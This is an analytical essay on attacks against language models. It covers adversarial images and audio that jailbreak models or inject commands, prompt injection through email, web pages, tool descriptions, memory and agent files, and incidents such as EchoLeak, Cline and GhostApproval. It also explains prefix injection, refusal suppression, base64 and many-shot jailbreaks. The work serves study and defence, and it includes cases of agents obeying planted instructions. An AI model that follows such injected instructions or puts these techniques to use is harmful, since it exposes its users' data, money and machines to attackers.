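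Text doesn't allow small steps of this kind. The gradient may point from the embedding of "forward" towards a slightly different vector, but no word has that vector. The program has to switch to another token, and the change may be too large for the gradient to predict its effect. So the program tries many substitutions and keeps the ones that help, which takes far more computation.

A picture also offers far more choice. An attacker who adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has

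log₂(50,000²⁰) = 20 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 312 bits

of choice. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If she may move each value at most 8 steps up or down, which is hard to see, it has 17 allowed settings, and she has

150,528 × log₂ 17 ≈ 615,000 bits.

*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison without limiting the change to each pixel. It counts about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible pictures, compared with 10¹²⁸ strings of 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000.

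These numbers don't measure how many inputs would work as attacks. Nearly all of the pictures might be useless to an attacker, and the smaller space of texts might be full of working attacks that no program can find. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, showed that the search programs of the time did miss attacks that existed. They built puzzles in which a program had to make GPT-2, a small early model, produce a particular rare token. They had already found a solution to each puzzle by brute force. The best search program solved 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution.

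### Many small changes that add up

Having many input values also helps an attacker, because small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. According to *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), researchers have suspected a link between input size and vulnerability since they discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a network fail. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) gave a simple argument for this link in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

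Take one artificial neuron that multiplies each of d pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Developers usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√d, so that the neuron's output keeps a steady size however many inputs it has. An attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. She raises the values that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative ones, so that every change pushes the output the same way. The total shift is about

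d × ε × (1/√d) = ε√d.

For an image with d = 150,528 values, √d is about 388, so an attacker who changes each value by at most ε can move the output by roughly 388ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move it by only about ε. Doubling the image's height and width quadruples d and so doubles the shift an attacker can cause, even though no pixel changes by more than before.

For a whole network, the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) takes the place of the weights. If gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i, the attacker can raise the loss by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this sum also grows as √d for a wide class of standard image classifiers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

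The argument is "first-order", meaning it treats the network as a straight line over the small distance the attacker moves. The proof also covers only untrained networks with weights of the usual starting size. In experiments, the pattern persisted after training, including training on adversarial examples, but it weakened and eventually disappeared as the training penalized large gradients more heavily. So large inputs make standard networks easy to attack by default, but the result doesn't show that every network with large inputs must be vulnerable. It also concerns image classifiers, which are a simpler case than language models with image encoders.

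### The first computed images

The early experiments on language models fitted the theory. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues compared searches through text with searches through images on open models trained to avoid abusive language. The best text search got Vicuna, one of these models, to produce a chosen toxic phrase in 8% of cases. The image search succeeded in every case against all three systems they tried, including MiniGPT-4, which is Vicuna with an image encoder attached. Vicuna's own weights were unchanged in MiniGPT-4, so the refusal training was the same and the attacker had only gained a better way to search.

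Qi and colleagues showed that one picture could work as a universal jailbreak. They adjusted it to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then put it in front of 40 harmful requests, many of which had nothing to do with those sentences. The share of answers that attacked people for their identity rose from 26% to 79%, and the share containing disinformation rose from 49% to 91%. They explain that the picture acts like a small amount of retraining. Developers sometimes adapt a frozen model to a new task by adjusting a few vectors at the start of its input, and the 32 positions a picture occupies let an attacker do the same.

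The high starting rates show that MiniGPT-4 refused rather little even before the attack. But the attack also worked on a model based on Llama 2 Chat, which had much more thorough refusal training. That model's rate of toxic answers on a standard set of prompts rose from 9% to 52%.

A text attack that used about twelve times as much computation did worse than the image attack. Qi and colleagues cautioned that better text searches might narrow the gap, and Carlini and colleagues predicted that a better search would break text-only models too. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that text alone could also work, publishing strings computed on open models that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

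Qi and colleagues also tested a defence that adds noise to each picture and has an image-generating model redraw it. Against their least restricted attack images, it cut the rate of toxic answers from 66% to 31%, slightly below the 35% for an unaltered picture. But they had computed those images against MiniGPT-4 alone, and an attacker who knew about the defence could have included it in the calculation.

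### Commands hidden in a recording

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, a system that uses gradients to hide a command in a song, a meeting recording or another clip that the victim gives to an AI assistant. The attacker has the model's weights but cannot see or change the victim's request.

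AudioHijack starts with about 15 seconds of ordinary sound and adjusts it until the model produces a chosen response, such as a call to the email tool. It does this for 100 sample requests at once so that the clip doesn't depend on any one of them. It also penalizes low attention to the clip, which shifts attention weight from the user's words to the clip. It shapes the changes to resemble a room's natural reverberation so that listeners don't notice them. Some models round sound to audio tokens, so a tiny change in the wave either leaves a token unchanged or replaces it, which gives no usable gradient. For these models, AudioHijack uses a smooth approximation of the rounding step to compute the gradient.

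Chen and colleagues tested altered clips on thirteen open audio models, with user requests that had not been used to compute the alterations. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. On two graphics cards, computing one attack took 32 minutes for a one-minute recording and 107 minutes for a ten-minute one. The longer recording weakened the attack. With only 15 seconds altered, success fell from 97% to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%.

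SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the other models, with success rates of 15–42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which restricts the search, while comparable models have more than 16,300. The number of options alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, since the smaller vocabulary offers about 10 bits of choice per token and the larger about 14. Coarseness may matter more, because a slight change in the sound usually leaves the tokens unchanged when there are few of them. That would be useful in a defence, but one model is weak evidence, and coarse tokens also lose detail that honest users need.

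Warnings in the prompt made little difference to most of the attacks. Asking the model to check its own answer for signs of injection caught 28% of them. A detector that looked for unusual attention to the clip caught 93%, but this fell to 69% when the attacker made the clip draw less attention to evade the detector. That change lowered the attack success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

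### Attacking a model nobody can download

Most gradient attacks need the model's weights, which the developers of many leading commercial models keep secret. An attacker can still compute a perturbation on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model whose weights are secret. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried seriously to do this in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and mostly failed.

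In a study of more than 40 open models, every image jailbreak worked on the model it was computed for, usually within 500 steps, and the models' refusal training didn't slow the search. But the images had almost no effect on any other model, even one that shared the same image encoder or language model. An image computed against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but still failed on every model outside the group.

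Schaeffer and colleagues got jailbreaks to transfer only between nearly identical models. When two models started from identical weights and one then received some extra training data, a jailbreak made for the first raised the second's rate of harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 88% on the model it was made for. Training the same model for longer was enough to make the effect fade. An attack developed on eight models closely related to the target was almost fully effective, except against one target whose developers had trained it in two stages instead of one.

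Qi and colleagues had earlier reported transfer among their three models, but they measured an increase in toxic text, which Schaeffer and colleagues point out is less than a full jailbreak. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image attacks don't exist, since they used only one family of search methods on the open models of 2024. Still, an image that works on one open model doesn't necessarily work on all the others, although Zou and colleagues' results with text strings had suggested that it might.

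Attacks transferred more often in the AudioHijack experiments, though under easier conditions. Chen and colleagues took clips that had worked on open models and played them to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Two were hosted versions of the same open models, and the clips succeeded against them 52–98% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. The third, Mistral's Voxtral Small, has the same audio encoders as the attacked model but a different, larger language model. The success rate against it ranged from 14% for inserting a precise phishing link to 65% for making the agent refuse its user's requests.

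The two hosted models fit Schaeffer and colleagues' finding about close relatives. Voxtral Small is harder to reconcile with it, since sharing an encoder didn't protect the model here and didn't help the attacker in the image experiments. The models came from the same company, which may matter, and sound may behave differently from images. A developer that releases a small open model can help attackers target a larger product built from the same parts.

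Keeping everything about a model secret would not prevent attacks that put written instructions in an image or spoken ones in audio, because these don't require a gradient. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume no inside knowledge of the model, while 16 assume full access.

### When a new modality would add no risk

A new modality adds risk only if it lets someone do something they could not do as easily with text. To resist jailbreaks, the model must therefore make the same decision about a request whether the user types it, photographs it or speaks it with an echo, and a picture or sound may affect that decision only through its meaning.

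The surest way to meet the standard is to convert everything to text first. In early voice systems, a speech recogniser wrote a transcript and the language model read only that. A perturbation can still cause a wrong transcript, but the user could have typed the same text, and the usual refusal training and filters cover it. Kumar and colleagues suggest a looser version, in which software compares how the model responds to a recording and to its transcript, and treats any difference as a sign of manipulation. They had not yet measured how well this works, and they expect that running it on every input could multiply the cost of each answer.

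The standard is harder to meet for prompt injection, because it also matters who can reach the new channel. Someone who doesn't know the owner's email address can still talk near her phone, and even a perfect transcript would deliver that stranger's instruction to the model. A song could also be altered so that its transcript contains a command the owner never heard. The channel would add no risk only if it were limited to people who could already reach the assistant some other way, or if nothing that came through it could count as an instruction, which would end voice control.

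Converting images and audio to text also discards much of what makes them useful. Chen and colleagues note that transcribing speech first loses acoustic information and slows the conversation. The loss is worse with photographs, because nobody knows in advance which details a user will ask about. If she sends a picture of a leaking boiler and the caption omits the position of a valve, an assistant that reads only the caption cannot tell her whether the valve is open.

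## How tools and memory add entry points and raise the damage

If a model only answers questions, a manipulated photograph can make it give a bad answer. If the model also has tools, the same photograph can make it forward its owner's mail or spend her money. Tools that read, such as a browser, give strangers more places to plant text, while tools that act, such as one that sends mail, increase the damage that text can do.

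### Counting the paths

Suppose the mail assistant can read messages, web pages and files, and can send mail, buy things, delete things and run code. A stranger's text can enter through any of the 3 reading tools and do harm through any of the 4 acting tools, which gives

3 × 4 = 12

paths from entry to damage. The owner then lets the assistant read her calendar and her team's chat, and also lets it edit the calendar and post to the chat. Now there are 5 × 6 = 30 paths. She has 57% more tools and 150% more paths, because each new reading tool can feed every acting tool.

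The product is an upper bound, since attacks along many of these paths would fail in practice. Strangers may be unable to write to a folder that only the owner uses. The software may ask her before each purchase, or may never offer two particular tools in the same session, and the model may ignore the planted text. The count is also a poor measure of risk, because it gives deleting a newsletter the same weight as draining a bank account. But it does show how quickly the number of combinations a developer has to check grows.

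The bound also assumes that the list of tools is complete and puts each tool on the correct side. A browser belongs on both sides because fetching a page can also send private data out, as Ayush Paul's attack on Claude showed.

### AgentDojo

A benchmark called AgentDojo uses the same kind of multiplication. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and an online bank. They wrote 97 tasks for a user, such as paying a bill, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Within each setting they paired every task with every goal:

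(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases.

In each case the attacker's text is somewhere a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email that the agent will read. As the agent works, its tool calls change the simulated inbox or account. Ordinary code then checks whether, for example, the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

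AgentDojo reports how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. All three measures matter because an agent that can't complete any tasks would also fail to carry out the attacker's instructions.

The original results are now out of date, but they show which attacks worked at the time. The standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 48% of cases when it used the correct names for the user and the model, and in about 23% when it got the user's name wrong. In the Slack setting, where strangers control much of what the agent reads, attacks succeeded 92% of the time. No attack achieved a goal that required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal details.

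One simple defence had the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted text, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. Many tasks only involve reading, so for those the agent had no tools that could take actions for an attacker. The defence couldn't help in the 17% of cases where the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack, as when an agent needs a payment tool to pay a bill and the same tool can send money to the attacker.

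AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which adds longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. These instructions let a developer test whether an agent follows the useful lines of a README while ignoring the hostile ones.

### The lethal trifecta

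Some combinations of tools are more dangerous than others. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it to them. Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the agent's way to send data out, which left the model as easy to mislead as before.

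Blocking the way out is harder than it sounds. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files, couldn't send mail at all, yet researchers at Aim Security got data out of it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, named after the flaw, trace the attack step by step:

- An outsider sent an employee an email that read like an ordinary business request, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
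- The employee later asked Copilot a question, and its search brought the email into the context along with internal documents.
- Following the planted text, the model put confidential details into the web address of an image. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers but missed one way of writing them.
- The chat window tried to load the image automatically. A security policy let it contact only approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address it received, and this carried the data to the attacker's server.

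The chat window that loaded the image wasn't a tool, so a list of Copilot's tools would not have included this route for data to leave. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published its findings, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

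Reddy and Gujral overstate when they call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system. The product was real, but the attackers were researchers, and Willison's list has similar demonstrations from two years earlier on production systems.

Data theft requires all three parts of the trifecta: private data to steal, untrusted content to carry the attacker's instructions, and a way to send the data out. Other kinds of harm require less. In April 2026 Google published a scan of public web pages that found hidden commands to delete every file on the reader's machine. Such an attack needs only an agent that reads the page and can run the command. In AgentDojo's bank, an attacker can take the user's money without learning anything private. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a hotel listing that gets an agent to recommend that hotel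 every time. The agent needs no tool for taking actions in that case, because the user acts on the recommendation herself.

Of the three conditions, only untrusted content is necessary for every indirect injection. The only other requirement is that something the model produces has consequences. Willison offered the trifecta as a warning about stolen data, so these cases don't refute him, but an owner who used it as a complete safety check would wrongly approve an offline assistant that can delete her files. The trifecta also treats the conditions as separate, but they are hard to separate when a tool runs code, because code can usually both read files and open connections.

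### Memory, tool descriptions and other agents

An assistant without memory starts each session with an empty context, so a planted instruction disappears when the session ends. An assistant with memory saves notes, such as the owner's favourite airline, and the software adds them to later contexts. If a stranger's email gets the model to save a false note, the note will carry over into later sessions and look like something the owner said.

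Memory can also reopen attack paths that the owner has closed. Suppose she lets the assistant read mail only in one session and make payments only in another. If the sessions share a memory, an email read on Monday can influence a payment on Friday. A malicious note saved in memory also gives the attacker a new attempt in every session, so a 2% chance of success per session becomes about 64% over 50 independent sessions.

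Software could store the source of each note the model saves. That works for a sentence copied from one email, but a model often condenses several emails and a conversation into one line, which has no single source.

A long session carries some of the same risk. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection could tell the agent to wait until the user requests something that needs the right tool. The original AgentDojo didn't test this, because it never gave the agent several tasks in the same context. Attacks on memory have been reported in the news, at least as demonstrations. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, includes poisoned memory among four attacks that research teams carried out on agents within ten days in July 2026.

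Third-party tools add text to the model's context, but the owner usually sees little more than each tool's name. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside programs. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and how to call it, and the software puts all the descriptions into the context so that the model can choose among the tools. In AgentDojo, the descriptions take up as many as 4,000 tokens.

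Whoever writes a tool's description can therefore put instructions in front of the model in every session, even if the model never calls that tool. A malicious weather tool's description could change how the model uses another company's mail tool. The model can't ignore instructions in descriptions, because it needs them to use the tools. If outside developers supply 4 of the owner's 11 tools, each of those 4 descriptions is another entry point, and the upper bound on paths rises from 30 to (5 + 4) × 6 = 54.

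Willison adds that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A vendor can block the routes by which data could leave its own product, but it cannot control what a customer connects to it. Reviewing each tool before installation helps only if the reviewed version is the one that runs. In September 2026 the security company AIR Security reported that four leading coding agents let a marketplace tie a plugin to a specific reviewed version but never verified that the code they installed matched it (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*).

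A harmful tool can do damage without misleading the model. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding* (2026) covers research by Adversa AI on coding agents that read a settings file inside each project. The file can name helper programs, which the agents start once the developer presses Enter to confirm that she trusts the folder. The helper then runs with her full permissions before the model processes any text, so even a model immune to prompt injection would not stop the attack.

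Cooperating agents add another way to lose track of who wrote a piece of text. Suppose one agent summarizes the owner's email, and another makes purchases but never reads email. Neither agent alone gives a stranger a way to spend the owner's money by emailing her. But if the summary turns a planted payment request into a to-do item, the purchasing agent receives it from a source that its developer told it to trust. The item is correctly labeled "from the mail agent," but the label doesn't show that a stranger wrote the request.

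Handing work from one agent to another can also hinder the attacker, because the planted instruction may be lost each time an agent rewrites the text. If half of all instructions get through each handover, only one in eight gets through three. But an attacker can write an instruction that makes the model copy it, as Håkon Måløy did in an attack on Copilot for Word that spread planted text into new documents. Developers can make it much harder for instructions to get through by allowing the mail agent to pass on only a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list.

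### Flaws in deployed agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they read strangers' code and comments, run commands and often have access to passwords. The clearest case from 2026 is Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up an automatic helper, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the helper could also run commands, so an instruction in the title of a bug report could make it run an attacker's code.

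The helper had no publishing passwords and no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a storage cache with the program that built Cline's nightly releases, and that program had the passwords. An attacker could leave altered files in the cache and wait for the release program to load them. Counting only the paths through the helper's own tools and permissions would have missed this route.

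The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and got no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the helper within 30 minutes, but while replacing its passwords it deleted the wrong publishing token. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours.

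Rizwan writes only that an attacker could have used the injection, but Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that someone did. He recovered a deleted bug report from late January from a public archive. Its title contained an injection copied from Khan's publicly visible test project. Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. He only infers that the same person published the altered version three weeks later, but the inference is reasonable.

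*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. Its title overstates the number of machines a little, since one machine can download a package many times. Rizwan says that nobody took any user data and that OpenClaw posed no security risk. An attacker with the same token could have sent those users malware.

Other agents had setups like Cline's. In April 2026, SecurityWeek reported that researchers had hijacked three that run on GitHub, made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub, by writing instructions into titles and comments. The researchers obtained credentials from Anthropic's agent and a key to a paid service from Google's.

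Asking the developer to approve each change should block many of these attacks, provided the developer can see what is being changed. In July 2026 Wiz's *GhostApproval* described a flaw in six coding assistants. A project can contain a file that is a pointer to another file elsewhere on the computer. If the README contains an instruction to edit the harmless-looking file and the developer approves the edit, the assistant changes a sensitive file instead. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code in AI* (2026) adds that Claude Code's reasoning had identified the real target in Wiz's test, but the approval box showed only the harmless name.

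Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw, and two other vendors acknowledged it without releasing a fix. Anthropic rejected the report because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. It also said it had added a warning about such pointers to Claude Code in early February as routine hardening, before Wiz reported the flaw. Anthropic's argument about the folder is reasonable, but its argument about the approval is weaker because the developer had agreed to change a different file. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

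Manus, an agent that can connect to Gmail, comes closest to the mail assistant. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the company Salt Labs sent Manus emails containing hidden instructions. Manus noticed the undisguised instructions and warned the owner. When Salt Labs disguised a small, harmless program in an obscure encoding, Manus decoded it, ran it and warned the owner only afterwards. The discovery led to a patch. TechRadar also cites a survey by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email, 33% to their browser and 20% to financial accounts.

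### Attacks outside the laboratory

In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported what may be a criminal attack. Coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md, where developers leave standing instructions. The company Forever Security said it had found one in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes, with instructions to install malware and hand over login tokens. Such a file works much like a planted memory, because it stays on the disk and has no effect until somebody starts an agent in that folder.

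Forever Security said it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It couldn't determine how the file got there but suspects that a compromised website made the browser save it. The company later reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code. It has a commercial interest in the story, and a single customer's case is little evidence of how common such attacks are.

Google's April study gives a better idea of how often people try prompt injection. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. They searched for phrases typical of injections, but many of the initial matches came from articles about prompt injection. They then had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand.

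Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, helpful notes for AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A few tried to steal data and some tried to delete files, but these attempts were crude, and most seemed to be experiments by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

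Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), but two data points are weak evidence of a trend. Google gives no absolute figures, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't explain whether it adjusted for the size of the monthly archives, and an increase from 2 to 3 billion pages would be 50%, more than the rise in detections. The scan left out most social media and couldn't cover email, where the mail assistant gets most of its text from strangers.

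Later reports suggest more serious intent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

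Documented harm is still small. Cline is the only case here in which a prompt injection appears to have put unwanted software on many users' machines, and that software was benign. A criminal may have targeted Forever Security's customer, but the customer suffered little harm. Researchers staged the other attacks, and the hostile web pages have no confirmed victims.

Some thefts may have gone unnoticed. The EchoLeak email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image. ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the stolen data would have left from the service's servers, which the victim's employer did not monitor. But Google's scan, which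 counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, also found few serious ones.

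## Whether more capable models are easier or harder to attack

Upgrading the model in the mail assistant gives attackers new abilities to exploit, even if the assistant gets no new tools, but the new model may also be better at recognising an attack. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly on models from 2023 to 2025. Whether attacks become easier or harder depends on whether the improvement is in the model's size, the time it spends reasoning, or the attacker.

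### Two ways refusal training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two explanations for jailbreaks that people in the field still use.

One source of weakness is competing objectives. Training rewards a chat model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, and an attacker can word a request so that these objectives conflict. In a prefix injection, the user tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful sentence of agreement. The instruction is harmless, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal then becomes unlikely, because people who write such sentences seldom go on to refuse. In refusal suppression, the user forbids apologies and other words that refusals normally contain.

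Wei and colleagues tried these on 32 requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 complied with 3% when asked directly, 22% after a prefix injection and 25% under refusal suppression. When they changed the prefix injection's cheerful opening to a plain "Hello!", its rate fell to 6%, and when they reversed the refusal suppression rules about apologies, that rate fell to zero. So the particular wording mattered, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

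They argue that a larger model would have the same problem, because the conflict is in the training objective. The published recipe on which OpenAI based GPT-4's training maximises something like

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ E[log π(x)]

where r(y) is the predicted human preference for an answer y. The KL term measures how far the model π has moved from the original model π₀, and the last term rewards π for still predicting ordinary text x. Refusals improve the first term, but the other two hold the model close to its old habits, whatever its size.

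This shows only that refusal is one consideration among several, not that an attack must succeed. A large enough penalty for dangerous answers can still make the model refuse whenever its objectives conflict. But the developer can apply that penalty only to inputs that appear in training.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general skills from a wide range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can have skills that refusal training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues encoded their requests in base64 and asked for encoded answers. The attack worked on 34% of requests against GPT-4, but on only 3% against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the question.

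Role-play attacks, by contrast, worked less often on the more capable model. The most popular one succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% against GPT-4. Claude v1.3 resisted all such attacks, but it also refused harmless requests in the same format. Yet for every request Wei and colleagues tested, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each of the three models. GPT-4 was harder to break than GPT-3.5 Turbo with some attacks and easier with others.

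The comparison is limited because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differ in more than capability, and OpenAI has never published the details of their training. But the same pattern has appeared since, such as in the models that refused typed requests but answered spoken ones that had an echo, and in the agent Manus, which caught plainly written instructions but ran an encoded program.

Attackers can also combine techniques. Prefix injection, refusal suppression and base64 together succeeded on 56% of the requests to GPT-4, and adding constraints on style and format raised this to 94%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines attacks that a model can resist individually into an input very different from anything in its safety training. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills, so a developer can't train on all of them.

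### Does a safeguard have to match the model?

Wei and colleagues infer that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. If a model can decode base64 but its safeguard classifier can't, an attacker can get a dangerous request past the classifier by writing it in base64. The researchers expect the problem to grow as models learn subtler ways to hide one message in another.

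The argument holds for recognising attacks, but a safeguard can also act on what it doesn't recognise. A simple filter in front of the mail assistant could reject any message it can't read. Few honest correspondents write in base64, so rejecting it would do little harm, but a filter that couldn't read Welsh would block more legitimate messages. The filter would also fail against a message that it reads as an ordinary invoice but that carries a second meaning for the main model, because it would detect nothing it couldn't read. The safeguard therefore needs to match the model only in the skills that the developer lets strangers use, though for a general assistant that is most of them.

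Making a safeguard as capable as the model isn't enough either. GPT-4's refusals could in principle draw on all of its abilities, but the base64 attack still worked on a third of requests. The model could read the request and could have judged it dangerous, but its training hadn't connected those abilities. A capable safeguard has to use its abilities to decide whether to comply, which is roughly what developers hope reasoning will achieve.

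### Learning from examples in the prompt

Attackers could also exploit models' growing ability to read long contexts. At the start of 2023, a typical model could read about 4,000 tokens at once, according to Anthropic's (2024) summary of its own research. A context of that size holds about 40 exchanges of 100 tokens each, while a million-token context holds 10,000.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) describes an attack that fills the model's context window with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one dangerous question after another, followed by the attacker's real question. Models are good at continuing a pattern from examples in their context. With enough examples, Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and several other models of the time answered the real question too.

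People often say that the attack's success follows a power law. More exactly, the law applies to the negative log-likelihood of the harmful response, a measure of how unlikely the model finds it, as *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. If p is the probability of that response after n examples, then

−log p = C × n^(−α)

for some constants C and α. Suppose, purely for illustration, that C is 8 and α is ½. The probability is then 0.03% after one example, 2% after 4, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. A test with four examples would suggest that the model is fairly safe, and the same attack would work more often than not for someone with a longer context to fill.

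*Many-shot Jailbreaking* also plots power laws for harmless tasks, including trivia and common-sense questions. The attack therefore seems to use the same ability that lets an owner teach her assistant a filing system by showing it some sorted emails, and removing that ability would make the assistant worse.

Developers may be able to defend against many-shot jailbreaks without removing the ability these attacks exploit. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes the attack as something close to temporary retraining, in which each harmful example moves the model's internal vectors a little further from the region associated with refusal. Its remedy is to add one fixed example of safe behaviour to the context. This substantially reduced the attack's success on open and commercial models and left their usefulness mostly intact. But an adaptive attacker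 can plan around a fixed example.

In early tests of indirect injection, models that were better at following instructions also obeyed more injected instructions. Suppose an assistant has to translate an email that contains an order to reply with a single word. A weak model translates the order along with the rest, while a better instruction-follower may obey it. When larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones, researchers call it inverse scaling. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 work by McKenzie and others as evidence that scale makes some problems worse.

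Those early models had little or no training to recognize which instructions to ignore. Once developers add such training, being good at following instructions can also help a model obey the developer's instruction to ignore commands in a document. Inverse scaling in old models is therefore good evidence of a mechanism that can make more capable models easier to attack, but it doesn't reliably predict how a current model will behave.

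### What size alone does

Howe and colleagues tested the effect of model size more systematically than earlier public work had. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Pythia is a family of open models built for this kind of comparison. Most of the models did simple classification, such as deciding whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. The attacks added a short string, chosen at random or by a search program, to the end of the text to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Success is easy to judge because nobody has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

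Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the strongest search attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

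Howe and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked a model and trained it on the attacks they found. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, though each example took more computation. They were also more resistant when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. When the attacker moved it to the beginning, no model of any size reliably stayed resistant.

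They then asked who gains when both sides spend more. For a fixed model, the attack computation A needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time grew with the defence computation D roughly as

A ∝ D^s, with s below 1.

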